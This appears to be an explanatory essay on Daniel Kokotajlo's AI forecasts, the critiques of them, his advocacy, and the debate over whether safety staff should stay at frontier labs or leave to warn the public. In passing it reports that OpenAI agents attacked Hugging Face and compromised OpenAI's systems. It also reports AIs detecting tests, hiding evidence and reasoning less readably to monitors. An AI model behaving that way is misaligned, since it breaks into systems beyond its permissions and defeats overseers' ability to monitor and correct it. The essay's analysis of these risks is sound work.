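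The November evidence was more directly relevant to the criticism and favored the scenario. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. That share of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI 2027 had looked worst on this measure, but the scenario does not reach that level until five months later. However, METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI's share were still 80%, AI alone could be making progress as little as 1.2 times or as much as 2.4 times as fast.

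An outside assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), also called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. Todd took the 70–90% figure from the team, so that part isn't independent, but he compared revenue as well. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Other forecasters did far worse on mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

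The scenario has been roughly right about the direction of AI progress but has predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures. Its most extreme claims concern 2027 and later, so its accuracy for 2025 and 2026 can't settle whether they are right. Kokotajlo has said that the scenario felt more speculative than his 2021 post because its intelligence explosion begins after about two years of fairly ordinary progress.

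### What the critics got right

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal criticized the mathematics behind the dates. The team had extrapolated the "time horizon" of coding agents, meaning the length of task an AI can reliably complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. They gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years whether it starts at a minute or an hour. titotal argued that an assumption like this largely guarantees an early date, and that the data were too limited to justify it.

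The team conceded part of this. They apologised for a graph that did not represent the model's typical trajectory and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They defended guessing the highest score AIs could reach on one benchmark, arguing that this was better than fitting no curve. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were listing the disagreement over the accelerating curve among the method's "huge weaknesses". They now prefer to work from how much AI speeds up programmers.

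In his new calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the labs twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean AI could replace them. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. But the result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Working with the same evidence, Lifland gave a median date of January 2030 for AI replacing programmers, while Kokotajlo gave November 2027.

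titotal was right that these models are less solid than their decimals suggest. That doesn't mean AI will be slow. In August, the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be running at 1.7 times the normal pace by November, so when METR's report came out the model looked too cautious.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay also published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and argue that after a method is invented, people still have to build products around it and organisations have to change how they work, which takes decades. Adoption is even slower in medicine and transport, where mistakes can have serious consequences. On this view, a model can do extremely well on tests while the world changes at an ordinary speed.

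There is good evidence for part of this objection. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, although the models had exceeded nearly every forecast. But Kokotajlo also expects no large effects at this stage. He told 80,000 Hours that the labs intend to automate AI research before law or anything else, so most people would still be doing their jobs in the usual way while AIs became superintelligent inside the companies. Slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence about a lab that can use its own model the day it finishes training. The objection is stronger against his forecasts of what comes afterwards, such as the robot factories, where he relies on wartime comparisons and a guessed multiplier. It would also apply inside the labs if research turned out to depend on slow experiments that extra AI workers could not speed up.

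### From prediction to recommendation

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that AI 2027 was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. Its contents fit that description, but he also told 80,000 Hours that part of the motive was to "wake up the world", so they wanted readers to act even though they were not yet telling them what to do.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the story, the US and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Writing the plan out step by step makes it easier to see where it might fail. Within hours, a reader, Tóth Csaba, objected that the story needs political leaders to share the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that Washington takes over the companies.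 This is a serious gap, because the plan depends on governments to succeed.

That September, Kokotajlo took narrower requests to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, asking for much more transparency from the AI industry. About a thousand OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. He said there had been other rogue groups, including at least one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. METR could investigate only one of the incidents and got six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

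He also asked that computing power be shifted away from automating AI research. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that to, say, 10%, which would free the rest for safety research and for serving customers at lower prices. This would reduce research computing to a fifth, which would slow the race but not stop it. He had told 80,000 Hours that the computing power used for training grew about threefold a year. If a lab's total keeps growing at that rate, its research computing would return to its old absolute size in about 18 months, though it would still be a fifth of what it would have been without the cut.

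He thought action was urgent because problems will get harder to notice. AIs increasingly know when someone is testing them, the written reasoning that researchers use to monitor them is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide evidence. If such systems design their successors, people will depend on the AIs' explanations of what is happening. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported a related warning in *The window for action may close*. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

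Campaigning gives people a reason to trust his forecasts less. Someone who wants a slowdown benefits when the danger looks close, and the November post announced shorter timelines and called for a pause within a few paragraphs. In August the team admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing their numbers. They also decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. That choice makes sense for a debate about whether to slow down, but if governments intervene, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

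His record is a reasonable defence against the charge that he shades his forecasts to support his advocacy. Through 2025 he moved his median estimate for AGI later, which made his warnings easier to dismiss, and he published his misses along with his hits. An advocate who was shading his numbers would probably not have done that. Others can also rerun his models using their own assumptions. A senator has good reason to take his dated, checkable predictions seriously, but also to want a second opinion on how much computing power to take away from the labs, because a good forecasting record counts for less on that question.

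### What he can no longer see

Kokotajlo lost access to much of the evidence when he left OpenAI. When he and Lifland graded AI 2027, they could only guess whether any lab had done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, because the companies do not publish such figures. Their estimate of how much AI helps programmers relied on surveys that Anthropic had chosen to release, and their biggest update of 2026 came from METR's report. He still talks to people at the labs, but he cannot check what they tell him against internal data, and what he remembers from OpenAI is confidential and more than two years old.

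This has probably already affected his forecasts. In April 2026 the team noted that some lab researchers they respected expected automated AI research sooner than the team did. They gave this view only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed. By November the whole team had moved their forecasts sharply towards it.

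## Staying inside or leaving: the arguments and the evidence

The argument for staying at a frontier lab is that the labs make the decisions that matter, staff can change those decisions, anyone who replaced a worried employee would probably care less about safety, and outsiders can't see unreleased models or internal data. The argument for leaving is that staff seldom change the big decisions, their pay and colleagues alter their judgement, their work speeds up the race to AGI, and a public exit informs the people who can regulate the whole industry.

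80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of experts for its advice on working at frontier AI companies. Its overall answer, as revised in 2024, is "it's complicated". It thinks some safety, governance and security jobs there may be among the most useful anywhere, but that most other jobs mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. Kokotajlo worked in governance, one of the areas where the case for staying is strongest.

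Both sides accept that the labs make important decisions. Kokotajlo wants governments to take some of those decisions away from the labs, which would be pointless if the decisions didn't matter.

### Can staff change a lab's decisions?

Kokotajlo says his appeal to Altman changed little. 80,000 Hours says that hoping to change a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, and that internal complaints and resignations will often make no difference.

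A later warning was more specific than Kokotajlo's but no more effective. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from House Democrats, who cite the New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

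Employees have had more success in large groups. After the break-in, more than a thousand staff at the leading labs signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Of the signers, 394 were OpenAI employees. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators more access, and by late October, Constantin reports, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. That is far more than Kokotajlo got by asking. But the company also faced public embarrassment and questions from Congress, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed.

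The clearest example of staff power is the November 2023 protest, when employees helped reverse the biggest decision the board could make, the firing of Altman. Safety-focused directors lost their seats as a result. So staff can change a lab's decisions, but a minority worried about safety can't count on the majority to use that power as the minority would like.

### Replacements and the race

The replacement argument depends on how much more a researcher would accomplish than their replacement. If a careful researcher would do ten useful things in a year and the next-best candidate would do eight, staying adds only two. A successor to Kokotajlo might never have asked Altman to pivot to safety, but the request achieved little, so OpenAI's safety work lost little in that respect when he left.

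Jan Leike's departure better supports the case for staying. As head of the superalignment team, he was senior enough to argue for its share of computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of his resignation and moved its members to other groups. When a senior person leaves, their whole programme may end, which is worse than someone less concerned taking over.

People also excuse harmful work on the grounds that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, hiring that person makes the harm greater. Someone who thinks they are hard to replace in safety work may also be hard to replace in work that makes AI more powerful.

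Safety research can reduce the risks of AI and also speed up its development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make AI do what people want. It also made models much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but experts disagree about which research does. Campaigners for a pause, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, think safety-minded staff should quit. The objection that safety work speeds up AI applies only weakly to Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI, because forecasting AI progress does little to improve models. It applies much more strongly to an engineer who improves training methods and hopes to be a good influence on colleagues.

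### Money, colleagues and judgement

Pay and friendships at OpenAI may have affected when Kokotajlo left, though he did not stay silent for money. He later thought he should have left before the board crisis, at least five months earlier than he did. 80,000 Hours reports that some people find it hard to leave a lab as soon as they think they should, because the pay is high and often rewards staying longer. It also reports warnings that people's views may drift towards those of their colleagues for reasons they would not endorse.

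These pressures have limits, since 394 OpenAI employees called for a slowdown even though many presumably held equity that it could make less valuable. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, and signers can keep their jobs, so it is a weaker test of independence than the one Kokotajlo faced.

### What outsiders can see, and who listens to them

Kokotajlo lost access to unreleased models and internal data when he left, and his forecasts have suffered for it. Outsiders can sometimes get that access. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers published a report on the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. No employee could have published such a report alone. But the researchers needed OpenAI's permission to see the records, and they needed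 an employee, Tomek Korbak, as their technical contact.

Whether a public exit informs regulators depends on what the person says afterwards. Kokotajlo's exit eventually led to a Senate hearing, though by then he had also written a widely read scenario. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, partly over the Hugging Face attack, and NPR reports that the researcher's warnings caught lawmakers' attention. Many people leave without explaining why, and senators can learn very little from those departures about what is wrong, or whether anything is. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four senior people in safety and ethics who had left OpenAI by that August, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

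### The Right to Warn letter

In 2024 Kokotajlo tried to make it easier for AI lab employees to warn the public without giving up their jobs. On 4 June, he and twelve other current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, signed by name, as did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

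The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell anyone. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were perfectly legal. Confidentiality agreements meant that an employee could complain only to the company that might be at fault. They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

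1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

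Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to change its exit terms, which met much of the first demand. The argument was mainly about confidential information. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel if one existed. Until then, employees would "retain their freedom" to go to the public, so that freedom would have applied immediately at any company without such a channel.

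Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, called this "obviously crazy". He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He argued that leaks from a frontier lab could be dangerous in themselves. He also said that lab leaders had always let employees voice worries about AI in public, on the understanding that they would not share confidential information. If safety staff broke that understanding, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and they would lose the influence that justified working there.

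Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, replied that this didn't have to happen. Colleagues included her in launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, though they knew she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. She also mentioned Anthropic's anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy.

Askell's experience is good evidence that a lab can welcome someone who might block a launch. It is weaker evidence of how a lab would treat someone who might reveal the launch plans to a newspaper, which was Achiam's main worry. Anthropic may also be more tolerant than its competitors. Achiam's description of OpenAI is incomplete too, because the chilling effect Kokotajlo described suggests that keeping secrets was not the only condition for speaking freely.

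Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but the fourth went too far. He argued that no company could credibly promise not to retaliate against leakers, and that the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He preferred a regulator who could hear secrets in confidence. If that failed and the danger was extreme, he thought an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought companies could reasonably agree not to sue or blacklist such an employee, even if they fired them.

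In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. This answers part of Achiam's objection, because the public could learn that a company had skipped a safety test without learning how to build the model. But employees would still have to decide for themselves which details were harmless, often while angry with their employer.

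Mowshowitz's position seems the most workable of these. A confidential route to a regulator preserves most of the trust that Achiam wanted to protect, and it gives the employee someone outside the company to tell. This works only if the regulator has the expertise to understand the warning and the power to act on it. Hilton made the related point that the public can't tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary commitments, and an employee who finds that it isn't may have nowhere outside the company to report it.

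California has since adopted part of this approach. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects lab employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions do not cover disclosures to the press or to a nonprofit such as METR, so they are much narrower than the letter's last principle.

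Crediting the letter with the law would be too generous, since many other people had campaigned for rules on AI. Kokotajlo judged that the whistleblower work had "gone OK", which seems about right.

### Departures and dismissals

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, a drop of nearly half. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected that they shared his worries about AGI. That October Fortune (2024) also reported that around half of the safety-focused staff had left, but it may have been repeating his estimate.

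The count shows why departures can hurt the people who remain. One researcher is about 3% of a group of 30 but about 6% of a group of 16, so each further resignation removes a larger share of the people who might object to a bad decision. But the count overstates the loss to AI safety as a whole, because some of those who left continued the same work elsewhere. OpenAI also kept hiring safety researchers. By 2026 its safety staff included Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic; Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research; and Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

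OpenAI fired all three around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised the Journal's report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while it was under way.

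Each gave a different account. Korbak said that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had done it, without giving details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to the people monitoring them. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material, and that he was told he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang said the company fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she said, she reported it within minutes.

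OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers it fired had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. An internal memo endorsed the researchers' recommendations, including keeping outside auditors and preserving the ability to monitor models.

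According to Constantin, it was later reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Both sides can use this detail, because people turn on that setting to hide leaks but also routinely for privacy. Since the messages were gone, the researchers could not use them to clear themselves.

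Part of the dispute may be about definitions. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. By Saunders' definitions, intellectual property is only one kind of confidential information, so a researcher could keep every trade secret and still discuss internal matters that the company considered private. The three have also denied more broadly that they shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge whether that is true. Wang's account confirms that there was an incident to investigate, but by her account it was a poor reason to fire someone.

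Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the firings weaken the case for staying. Working with outside experts was one of the main ways these researchers could be more useful inside than outside, and their former colleagues now have to guess how much contact is allowed. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October asking for a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

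In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner says that he had sent the board a memo about weak security, that the company reprimanded him for it, and that he was later told the memo was why he was fired instead of warned. The alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. He says he first removed anything confidential. OpenAI has denied that it fired him for raising security concerns. If his account is accurate, even taking a concern to the company's own directors was risky, which supports the letter's demand for an anonymous channel.

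### Other routes

Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Moving to another lab keeps researchers close to frontier models and lets them choose a company they trust more, but their work may then help that company compete in the same race.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a research nonprofit. He later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Directors have formal authority that Kokotajlo never had as an employee, but they can do little with it if managers withhold information.

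Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter without leaving Google DeepMind. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about, and that he signed because any lab trying to build AGI must earn the public's trust. Signing was probably easier for him than for someone with a specific complaint, but he showed that an employee could support the right to speak out without first resigning.
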